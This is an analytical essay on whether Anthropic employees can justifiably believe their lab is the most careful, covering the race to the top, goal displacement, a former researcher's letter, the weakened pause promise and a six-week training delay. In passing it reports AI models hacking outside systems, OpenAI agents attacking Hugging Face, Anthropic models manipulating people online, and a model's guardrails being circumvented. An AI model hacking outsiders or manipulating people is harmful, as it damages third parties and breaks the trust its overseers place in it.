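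Amodei's defence rests on the race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how it is supposed to work. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, and other companies can adopt them. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so companies that want to hire the same people have to match those practices. Its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. When candidates accept a job because Anthropic is known for a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

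On this account, a leading lab can do more to raise other labs' standards. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, and calls this a real tension. Amodei wrote in the October reply that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" from the frontier, and added in a footnote to the November essay that it still works to some extent from behind. Constantin reports Amodei as making a stronger claim, that the strategy only works at the frontier.

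The mechanism is plausible, and it gives a careful lab an answer to the charge that competition only makes companies worse. It is hard to tell how strong its effect has been. The evidence from hiring is Amodei's own recollection, and Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival labs do not prove that Anthropic caused them, since all the labs faced the same regulatory pressure. The mechanism also depends on practices that candidates and customers can see. A company gains little in the job market from precautions with models it uses only internally, though those precautions may matter a great deal.

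The race to the top assumes that rivals will improve under the right pressure, which fits badly with the belief that only one lab can be trusted. If it succeeds completely, several labs will be careful, and it will matter much less which of them is ahead.

Amodei then lists nine decisions from the past year that cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The most striking concerns Mythos, a class of models that Anthropic first had in February 2026. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against the models' use in cyberattacks and made them generally available. Amodei estimates that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He adds that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against the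 company.

Amodei also cites Anthropic's part in passing SB 53, California's AI safety law, at a time when regulation was unpopular, and says Anthropic had argued for a stronger version. Mowshowitz summarises the rest: a policy essay, a clash with the Pentagon, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, extensive safety reports, and a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He accepts that these involved substantial sacrifices, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases.

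### Calvin's list and "second place"

Calvin also listed nine decisions, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Four concern the pace of Anthropic's work. It set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on using AI to speed up its research, and reached the point where Claude leads 26% of its AI development tasks. Two concern its commitments. Anthropic dropped its promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that risks were under control, and wrote a second, weaker framework with no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

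The remaining three concern what Anthropic told the public and lawmakers. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic attributed incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders to "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It also circulated the draft bill and commented that "you can't do safety from second place".

Calvin does not name the person who made that comment, but places it just after Anthropic joined its main rivals in a shared promise on safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to police themselves, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

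Taken literally, the comment is false by Amodei's own account, since the race to the top still partly works for a lab that is behind. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's history, because the company developed Constitutional AI and held back the first Claude years before it took the lead. If every lab believed the comment, each would think it had to be first, and those behind would have a reason to cut corners until they led. A milder reading, that the leading lab has more influence over rivals and lawmakers, is much easier to defend. It is also compatible with Anthropic giving up some of its lead, as it did with Mythos.

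According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the four items about pace were ordinary business and predated the call to slow down. He defended the changed commitments as necessary for flexibility. He took responsibility for the last three items, including the "second place" comment, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled them better. But he said his own list far outweighed Calvin's.

The two lists are hard to weigh against each other because both can be accurate. A company can refuse a lucrative customer on principle and also buy as much computing power as it can. The items Amodei called ordinary business do little to refute the claim that Anthropic is the most careful lab, since rivals presumably do similar things. But they do count against the idea that Anthropic is a different kind of company, which the strongest version of the special-trust claim assumes.

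### When several labs trust themselves

People at other labs have believed similar things about their own. Distrust of an existing lab led to the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic. When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI designed to be curious about the universe would be safer because it would find humanity interesting.

Comparable claims by Google DeepMind's leaders are harder to document. So8res attributes the excuse to AI leaders in general, but this is a critic's paraphrase. By signing the White House accord on self-policing, Google, Meta and xAI at least asked the public to trust them to police themselves, which is a much weaker claim than being the only trustworthy lab. OpenAI's leaders have also publicly rejected the strongest claim. Altman, for example, wrote that no lab could ensure a good future alone.

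Even so, the overlap raises what one can call the symmetry objection. If the staff of five labs each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least four groups are wrong, though all of them may be sincere and intelligent and have reasons that seem good to them. An engineer whose only evidence is that they and their colleagues are convinced should therefore put their chance of being right at about one in five.

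Staff's conviction that their lab is the most careful could still be some evidence that it is, if conviction is more common at the lab that deserves it. Suppose there are five labs, and staff would be convinced 90% of the time at the most careful one and 60% of the time at any other. The chance that a convinced group is right is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 4 × 0.6), or about 27%, which is hardly better than the 20% chance of picking the right lab at random. The 60% is invented, but a high figure is reasonable because people tend not to join a lab they distrust, and some of those who come to distrust their lab leave.

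The symmetry objection works best against the boldest version of the special-trust claim, that one's own lab is the only safe one, because that can be true of at most one lab. The milder claim, that one's own lab is more careful than average, can be true of several labs at once, so staff at three of the five labs in the example above could believe it and be right. Defenders of special trust can answer the objection by retreating to the milder claim, but they then have to give up the conclusions that depended on the bolder one.

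### What could break the tie

Defenders of a lab can also cite its actions as evidence. Amodei's list is meant to provide such evidence, since actions that cost a company money are harder to fake than a mission statement. This reply is sound in principle, but its strength depends on whether a less careful company would have done the same things for other reasons. If a lab's record is five times as likely to come from the most careful lab as from any other, the 27% in the example rises to about 65%. If it is only twice as likely, the figure rises to 43%.

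*Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given way. But the dispute shows that Anthropic is confident in its own judgement as much as it shows that the judgement is good. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its commitment to safety gives it licence both to favour its business aggressively and to challenge the US government.

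Anthropic's support for regulation is more ambiguous. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Lowe Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. These critics have not shown that profit was the motive, and Amodei observed that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on the list. But export controls, for example, also hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so its support for the controls is weaker evidence of care than something that only hurts Anthropic.

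Delaying Mythos is better evidence, because Anthropic sacrificed some of what the special-trust claim implies people should protect. But a lab that delays a release gives up sales without necessarily slowing its research. Anthropic has also been less accommodating when others found the problem. According to Axios, Anthropic disputed the seriousness of a security vulnerability that the White House raised in the summer of 2026, and the government responded with export controls.

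OpenAI can point to costly decisions too. Altman said in September that the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay may have cost it less than it seems. Its staff could still sincerely list sacrifices, and Anthropic's staff would find that list as unconvincing as Calvin found Anthropic's.

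Outside assessments avoid some of these problems, because the same people judge every lab. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies for its July 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−, while xAI and Meta each got a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems at least as capable as humans.

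That result supports "we are the most careful" for Anthropic, though its lead over OpenAI was small. It doesn't support "only we can do it safely", because the panel thought nobody was ready. The result also relied heavily on what companies disclose, which favours a company that publishes a lot, and it came out before most of the events on Amodei's and Calvin's lists.

Later comparisons are less systematic. CA23's view that Anthropic's models behave better than OpenAI's is one writer's judgement. Incidents are a poor basis for ranking the companies because there are still so few. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Benton mentions that Anthropic's models have manipulated people on the internet. A severe incident at Anthropic next month could reverse the ranking even if neither company changed how carefully it works.

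The evidence makes it reasonable to think that Anthropic has been more careful than most of its rivals, and perhaps the most careful of them. An Anthropic employee who believes this has evidence as well as sincerity, and staff at xAI would have a hard time making the same case for their own company. But the evidence doesn't show a gap so wide that the world should depend on one company.

### "Not a safe AI company"

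On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a large group of outsiders published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a direct attack on the company's reputation. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing towards the recursive self-improvement it warns about, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

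The Center for AI Safety organised the statement. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Nate Soares. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that the signatories all saw the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

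The coalition is impressively broad, but its breadth doesn't show how Anthropic compares with other labs. Many signatories are mathematicians, philosophers or novelists with no special knowledge of the labs. Others have commercial interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. People who want AI development to stop and people who want it to go faster can both object to Anthropic's power, but they would disagree about what would make a lab better.

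The signatories single Anthropic out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". They do not claim that any rival is safer. A person could sign and still think Anthropic is the best of the frontier labs, because even the most careful lab can be dangerous. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement sixteen months after the institute's panel ranked Anthropic first.

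Amodei had answered versions of the charges about safety pledges and lobbying in the October reply to Calvin. On recursive self-improvement, the November essay proposes legal speed limits and says Anthropic has begun to adopt parts of the framework voluntarily. Amodei also denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". The essay rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. However, Anthropic would make that judgement itself, and the signatories say they do not trust it to do so.

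### How a member of staff could know

Staff know their own lab from the inside and its rivals mostly from the news. They hear the reasons for their own company's compromises, such as the need for flexibility, but see only the results of other companies' compromises. This makes their own lab look better than it would in a fair comparison. They also see problems at their lab that the public does not, so an employee who remains confident in it has some evidence that outsiders lack. People who have worked at two labs can compare them better than either group, though they usually had some reason to leave the first, which may bias them against it.

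The company also has reasons to look trustworthy to its own staff. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a highly critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic wants to keep its staff and is therefore under strong pressure to appear to follow their values. The post adds that, with Anthropic, it is "very unclear what they would do when it matters most". An employee should therefore give less weight to sacrifices that leaders advertise internally, and more to decisions that leaders had no reason to think anyone would notice. It also helps to decide in advance what would count against the lab, because almost any single decision can be justified afterwards.

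Amodei has proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, which could make the comparison easier. Anthropic has begun working with some. Evaluators inside one company can tell its staff whether that company is as careful as it believes. To find out whether it is more careful than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, they would need the same access there.

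## How serving the mission comes to mean keeping the company ahead

An employee can be right that their lab is the most careful one and still, without becoming cynical, end up protecting the lab at the expense of that care. The company starts as a way to make AI safer, and it does this better when it is strong. After some years of protecting that strength, staff may find it hard to name a situation in which they would give any of it up.

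Sociologists call this goal displacement, in which people start to value a means as an end. Robert Michels described it in *Political Parties* (1911), which drew heavily on Germany's Social Democrats. The party had built up offices, newspapers and a paid staff to transform society, and Michels argued that its leaders then grew timid because a bold move might provoke the state into destroying what they had built. Robert Merton wrote in 1940 about the "displacement of goals" among officials who follow rules so faithfully that they lose sight of the rules' purpose.

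### How the means becomes the end

Michels's party officials had wages and status to lose, as lab employees do. But a lab could reach the same result through good intentions alone:

1. The founders want advanced AI to go well and think a careful company could help.
2. The company needs money, computing power, talented researchers and the attention of lawmakers, and all of these come more easily to a company with leading models.
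3. Staff cannot see directly whether the world is getting safer, but they can see every week whether their models are ahead. The lead becomes their working measure of the mission.
4. Any proposal that would cost some of the lead now looks like a cost to safety, and whoever proposes it has to prove that the benefit is larger.
5. The lead only matters to the world if rivals would do worse with it, so staff get used to dwelling on rivals' faults.
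6. Distrust makes it harder to agree on anything with rivals. The race continues, and the lead seems more necessary than before.

Most of these steps are reasonable taken singly, and at no point does anyone decide to put the company first.

The link between distrust and caution is easiest to see with numbers. Take the invented example from earlier, in which a careful lab's AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the lab has an even chance of leading. Suppose that a delay for testing would cut its chance of leading from 50% to 45%. If the rival's risk is *R*, and the delay lowers the careful lab's own risk by *x*, the total risk stays the same when

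0.45 × (10% − *x*) + 0.55 × *R* = 0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × *R*

which gives *x* = (*R* − 10%) / 9. The delay is worth making only if it lowers the lab's own risk by more than that.

| What staff believe the rival's risk to be | How much the delay must lower the lab's own risk |
|---|---|
| 12% | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 1.1 points |
| 40% | 3.3 points |
| 100% | 10 points |

The delay is the same in every row. But someone who puts the rival's risk at 40% will demand three times as much risk reduction from it as someone who says 20%, and someone who is sure the rival would cause a catastrophe can accept the delay only if it removes the lab's own risk entirely. The standard staff set for every precaution therefore depends on their opinion of rivals, which rests on much poorer information than their opinion of their own lab.

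Goal displacement can only happen to an organisation founded for a purpose, so it fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than Google or Meta, whose businesses never existed to make AI safe. OpenAI's 2026 principles do not mention its stop-and-assist clause, and this could be an example of goal displacement. The most detailed description from inside a lab, though, is about Anthropic.

### Zarkesh's letter

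*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* is dated 26 November 2026, and Shaya Zarkesh revised it on 1 December. He had worked on training Claude to operate a computer as a person would, then led the infrastructure team. He writes that he left about three months before the letter, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. After he left, hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists strengthened his doubts.

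He thinks the founders sincerely believed that the world would be better off if the people building AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He also thinks that Anthropic selects for altruistic people, and that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world. But anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead". That makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier, whereas people who compromise for money at least have a chance of noticing that they are being selfish.

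Some coverage makes the underlying belief sound more extreme than it is. In *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, Faisal (2026) reports Zarkesh as arguing that Anthropic thinks it must lead because no other lab would take the right precautions. Zarkesh's actual argument requires only the belief that Anthropic is more likely than other labs to do good. The argument is more troubling for that reason, because staff who retreat from "only we can do it safely" to "we are more careful than most" are still exposed to the same process.

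Zarkesh writes that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely on the grounds that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. The company therefore has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, and of Sam Altman in particular, since a kinder view would make its own speed harder to defend. Individuals face the same pressure, he writes, when "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions." People whose identity rests on altruism find it painful to consider that their work may do harm, and Zarkesh found that possibility harder to dismiss as he saw other labs come to share Anthropic's worries.

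Zarkesh says he did not see how motivated his own reasoning was until he left, because his colleagues were intelligent, well-meaning and biased in the same direction. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, he called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there, but did not realise that its distrust might be turning important peers into enemies. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes him calling his earlier attitude to Altman "far too cynical".

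He credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research, working with politicians on regulation and doing an enormous amount to make people aware of AI's risks. He calls several of its recent decisions "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". But he thinks it has also sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself, by helping Chinese labs, which can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (a technique called distillation), and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He does not try to measure these effects.

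Zarkesh's main example of misplaced distrust began on 22 November, when OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict text, which labs normally guard closely, and proposed using such figures in a shared system of limits. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", though he concedes that OpenAI may expect a system built on that measure to suit it. 新浪科技's *研究者离职后公开信爆火* (2026), a Chinese account of the letter, reports that Amodei gave the disclosure one approving sentence in an essay of about 4,000 words on 30 November, which Zarkesh found dismissive. But Zarkesh also complains that Altman and Greg Brockman, writing on the same day, failed to respond to Anthropic's proposals. If each company ignored the other, the episode is weak evidence of a fault specific to Anthropic, and eight days is a short time to judge a response.

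Faisal, citing Business Insider, reports that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. A few days before Zarkesh made it public, a company spokesperson had told Nolan that "we remain true to our vision" of AI that puts safety and humans at the centre. Roger Dearnaley defended Anthropic's reasoning more fully in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. He argues that if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and only 60% when anyone else in the race does, then stopping alone is a bad bet, and Anthropic can consistently ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop first.

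The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends on the 60%. Dearnaley supports that figure by saying that Amodei seems to have come away from working closely with Altman with little confidence in his judgement and integrity. Zarkesh predicts that defences of Anthropic will rest on this sort of opinion. The opinion may still be correct, since an incentive to think badly of Altman doesn't make him trustworthy, and Zarkesh himself thinks Anthropic has historical reasons for its distrust.

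Zarkesh's own testimony needs the same caution, because a person who has given up a job they were proud of also has a reason to conclude that leaving was right. He says his later conversations convinced him that it was. The letter is most useful as a description of how the reasoning works, and readers can check that description against what Anthropic has done.

### From doubting capabilities research to leading it

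Zarkesh describes Anthropic as first doubting whether to do capabilities research (work to make models more powerful), then keeping near the frontier, and then pushing it forward. He joined in October 2024, so he cannot have seen the early doubts himself. Other evidence supports the two later stages. The delay to the first Claude and the ordinary pace of Anthropic's models before late 2025 are consistent with keeping near the frontier, and its present lead and heavy use of Claude in research are consistent with pushing it forward.

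Goal displacement is one explanation for this sequence. Another is that Anthropic learned something, for example that lawmakers and rivals ignore a lab with second-rate models. A third is that frontier research became so expensive that only a company with frontier products could pay for it. A simpler explanation than Zarkesh's for a weakening of the original purpose is that newcomers may care less about it. Nolan reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community, and that former employees say Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. But two of the founders still run the company, so new recruits can't fully explain its strategy.

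The direction of the changes is a rough guide to whether the company was learning or its goal was being displaced. People who follow the evidence should sometimes reach inconvenient conclusions. If Zarkesh's history is right, both changes in Anthropic's attitude to capabilities research made the company's principles easier to reconcile with its commercial position. The evidence could have supported both changes, but the pattern should still make an employee suspicious if the next change also suits the company.

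### The promise to pause

A written commitment is easier to track over time than an attitude. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace what happened to the policy. They write for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but the views are their own.

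The 2023 policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. This was close to an ideal protection for staff who worried about goal displacement, because it specified in advance when the company would have to put safety ahead of keeping its lead.

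The first version of the policy also had a footnote that allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version made this exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then invest significantly in making the case for US government action. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause.

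Few people outside Anthropic seem to have understood how conditional the promise was. In a LessWrong discussion, *responsible scaling policy v3*, one commenter recalls that Anthropic employees they spoke with in earlier years did not describe the policy as depending on what other companies did. This is only one person's memory, but Williams and Freund also conclude that Anthropic let people think the pause was binding. If employees also thought it was binding, the promise was part of the mission narrative, and some careful people may have joined because of it.

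Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on every developer, and if Anthropic slowed down while others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026).

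The company also said that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. In version 3.0, Anthropic adds that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or what protection will be enough, so it now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead of following fixed levels. When Nathan Calvin raised the matter in October, Amodei defended the company by saying it needed flexibility.

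The collective action argument is the replacement claim again. It is less convincing as a reason to withdraw a promise to pause than as a reason not to pause alone, because such a promise only matters when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and the footnote shows that Anthropic foresaw in 2023 that it would have rivals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the change means Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if somebody else releases one first, and mocks this as the excuse that "they started it".

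The argument about bad incentives is stronger, because it concerns the policy's failure to serve its own purpose. If the rule discouraged honest reports of danger, keeping it for appearances would have been goal displacement, as Merton described it. The evidence may also stay ambiguous for years, with nobody able to show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. A lab that stopped during that time might persuade nobody and still lose its influence.

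Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted most of it. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, used its exit clause and pretended the added risk was small, or dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last option, and say they never thought a pause was likely. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better ones at comparable cost.

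But they are right that a pause by a leading lab would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies continuing will not have the same effect. Version 3.0 introduced such reports, which are due every three to six months and cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. It also introduced a public list of safety goals that are explicitly "no hard commitments". Staff with ordinary clearance can read the reports unredacted and can flag violations of the policy anonymously. They may therefore learn sooner that their company thinks it is taking an unacceptable risk, but they can no longer point to a rule under which it should stop.

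The change matters most for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one, a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic has told investors it may be about to reach. At that threshold, the company promised to pursue the relevant goals on its list.

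Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is that no lab can slow down alone, Anthropic should be pressing hard for regulation. In early 2026 they thought it was doing less than its own reasoning called for. By November its position was stronger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei as saying that governments should be able to block the training and internal use of frontier models as well as their release. Amodei also says that federal law should mostly set a floor that states can exceed, although the draft bill that leaked from his company a month earlier would have overridden a good deal of state law.

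On balance, the removal of the pause looks more like a fix for a badly designed promise than proof that Anthropic had forgotten its purpose. But it left the company with no published condition under which it must give up its lead, apart from Amodei's general assurance that it would stop if it lost faith in building AI safely.

### A licence to compete

Ben Thompson, a business analyst, argues that belief in the mission makes commercial aggression easier, whereas Zarkesh worries that it makes sacrifices harder to justify. Thompson was writing in June 2026, after Anthropic had held Mythos back as too dangerous for the public but then released Fable, a version with added guardrails that somebody soon got around. When the government's export controls cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company disabled the models for all customers to comply, while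 arguing that the flaw was narrow. Thompson asks why a company would release something so dangerous and then fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want.

Thompson thinks the caution over Mythos was justified and the later conduct understandable as business. Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars on models that open-source developers, mostly in China, soon copy and give away. To escape this, a lab has to win a direct relationship with users, which it can't do with a model it keeps to itself. Any lab would feel this pressure, but Thompson writes that "what makes the company unique is how it justifies" its actions. He thinks these justifications give the company a kind of magic and also give cynics their material. Staff who think their success makes the world safer can compete as hard as anyone without feeling they have compromised.

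Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Fable for frontier AI development are a good illustration. EconoTimes reports that the company feared helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. The restrictions may well be a sensible precaution, but they also deny competitors a very good tool. When safety and commercial advantage are both reasons for a decision, outsiders can't tell which one motivated it, and the people who made it may not know either.

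Still, many technology companies compete fiercely without such a mission, so Anthropic might have behaved much the same way without the belief. Thompson's argument is more persuasive about how staff feel about competing than about why the company competes.

### What Anthropic has given up

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down while its rivals carried on, which it would never do if goal displacement were complete. StanislavKrym reproduces the passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic decided it needed better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. The company therefore delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No safety incident had prompted the decision. ABC News covered the delay in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026),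 and Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

新浪科技 reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, safety and monitoring, and plans to move more than 100 others. Besides admitting embedded evaluators, the company is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve the next one, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry.

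Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has estimated how long a delay these measures would cause. According to the group's model, the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. That figure is probably a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These are medians of very uncertain projections, but they suggest that the pretraining delay, which drew the most dramatic headlines, has the least effect.

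That is an estimate of what the world gains, but what the company thought it was giving up is better evidence of whether the mission still outranks the company. Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. EconoTimes reports that the investment firm Wedbush expected little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs, so what Anthropic gave up, if anything, was mostly competitive position. It may have lost less of that than it seems, since Dearnaley says that safety problems forced OpenAI to slow down by a similar amount this autumn, and a delay does less harm to a company's position when its nearest rival is delayed too.

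Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the pause is real, since a lab that had just finished pretraining could spend six weeks on later training stages it had already planned. Someone suggests in reply that an insider would expose such a public deception. Embedded evaluators could check this more reliably, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

Despite these doubts, the delay is evidence against the bleakest version of the story. Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic slowed part of its work before anything had gone wrong and without waiting for anyone else. Zarkesh includes the delay among the sacrifices that deserve credit. It was also an inconvenient change for the company, and his history of its attitude to capabilities has no changes of that kind. But Anthropic was under unusual public pressure by then, after Jacob Coxon's resignation in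 September and the November statement calling it unsafe, so the decision may be weaker evidence of how it would act without public scrutiny.

### Decisions that would put the mission first

Anthropic could lose six weeks and probably still lead. A decision that risked the lead would be much better evidence. By the company's own theory, second place would be a loss but not a disaster, because the race to the top still partly works when the company is behind. Second place might even have a benefit. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a leading lab draws others into the race towards superintelligence as well as the one towards better safety practices. Anthropic's leaders should be able to describe something that would be worth losing the lead for.

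One possible test of whether the mission comes first is a shared limit that favours a competitor. Zarkesh points out that every proposed mechanism will favour some labs over others, and that there will be reasonable arguments against almost all of them. Staff could therefore reject each proposal on its merits without noticing that they had rejected every one. Anthropic or OpenAI would pass the test by accepting a workable limit that left the other better placed.

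Another would be to obey an outsider's objection. Anthropic chose the November delay itself, for reasons it judged sufficient. It would give up more by halting a training run that embedded evaluators thought unsafe, even though its own leaders disagreed. It could also publish what evidence would make it stop. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause has faults, but it does include a typical trigger.

An employee can test whether the company has displaced the mission in their own thinking by imagining that OpenAI solved an important safety problem that Anthropic had worked on for years, and published the solution. This would make the world safer and weaken the argument that Anthropic has to lead. Some disappointment would be natural for anyone who had worked hard on the problem. But an employee whose first thought was to look for reasons why the solution couldn't be genuine would have grounds to wonder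 whether they were now protecting the company rather than the mission.

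## From believing in the mission to leaving the judgement to leaders

An employee who suspects that the company has displaced the mission can still avoid the question by leaving it to the people in charge. Deference means acting on a leader's judgement instead of one's own, on a question one has reason to judge for oneself. Whether to train a more dangerous model this winter is such a question, at least for the people who would train it. Trusting the payroll department to get the tax right is not deference in this sense.

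### Three engineers who all keep working

Suppose a lab starts training a new model before it has finished testing the last one, and three engineers keep working.

- Ana has read the strategy, compared it with what rivals are doing and questioned her manager about the parts that worried her. She thinks the decision is right.
- Tom can't see why the lab is doing this, but he assumes that its leaders know something secret about a rival or a government that justifies it.
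- Leila thinks the decision is wrong. She told her manager so, lost the argument and went back to work.

Only Tom clearly defers. Ana agrees with her leaders, and good evidence against the strategy would change what she does. Leila obeys but has kept her own opinion. If she had never told her manager that she disagreed, she would be silent as well as obedient. She might obey because of her pay or contract, or because she believes people should accept decisions when they lose a fair argument.

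An outsider would see only that all three people stay in their jobs, so a low resignation rate is weak evidence of how much staff defer. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project, recalled that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how their work would be used. They may have been deferring, or they may not have cared. The categories also overlap in practice. Ana's comparison with rivals probably depends partly on what her leaders have told her about them.

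Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, is a real example of someone close to Ana. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained a move from a grant-making organisation to a job helping to design Claude's character. Carlsmith thought that working at Anthropic might be the best way to help the transition to advanced AI go well, but was not confident of it, and wanted more direct data. Someone who takes a job partly to find out whether it is a good idea has left room for the answer to be no. (Carlsmith showed the essay to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, so it may not contain every doubt.)

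### What leaders know about rivals and governments

Tom's assumption is not silly. Leaders of frontier labs do talk to officials and competitors in private, and they can't repeat everything they hear.

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes how such knowledge can win an argument. Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic for part of the period from October 2022 to May 2023, when about forty people shared its San Francisco office. He says his account does not describe Anthropic in general. He warns that he was a junior employee there for a short time, wrote little down, and gives the gist of conversations from memory. He also remembers the emotionally intense moments best and changed some personal details.

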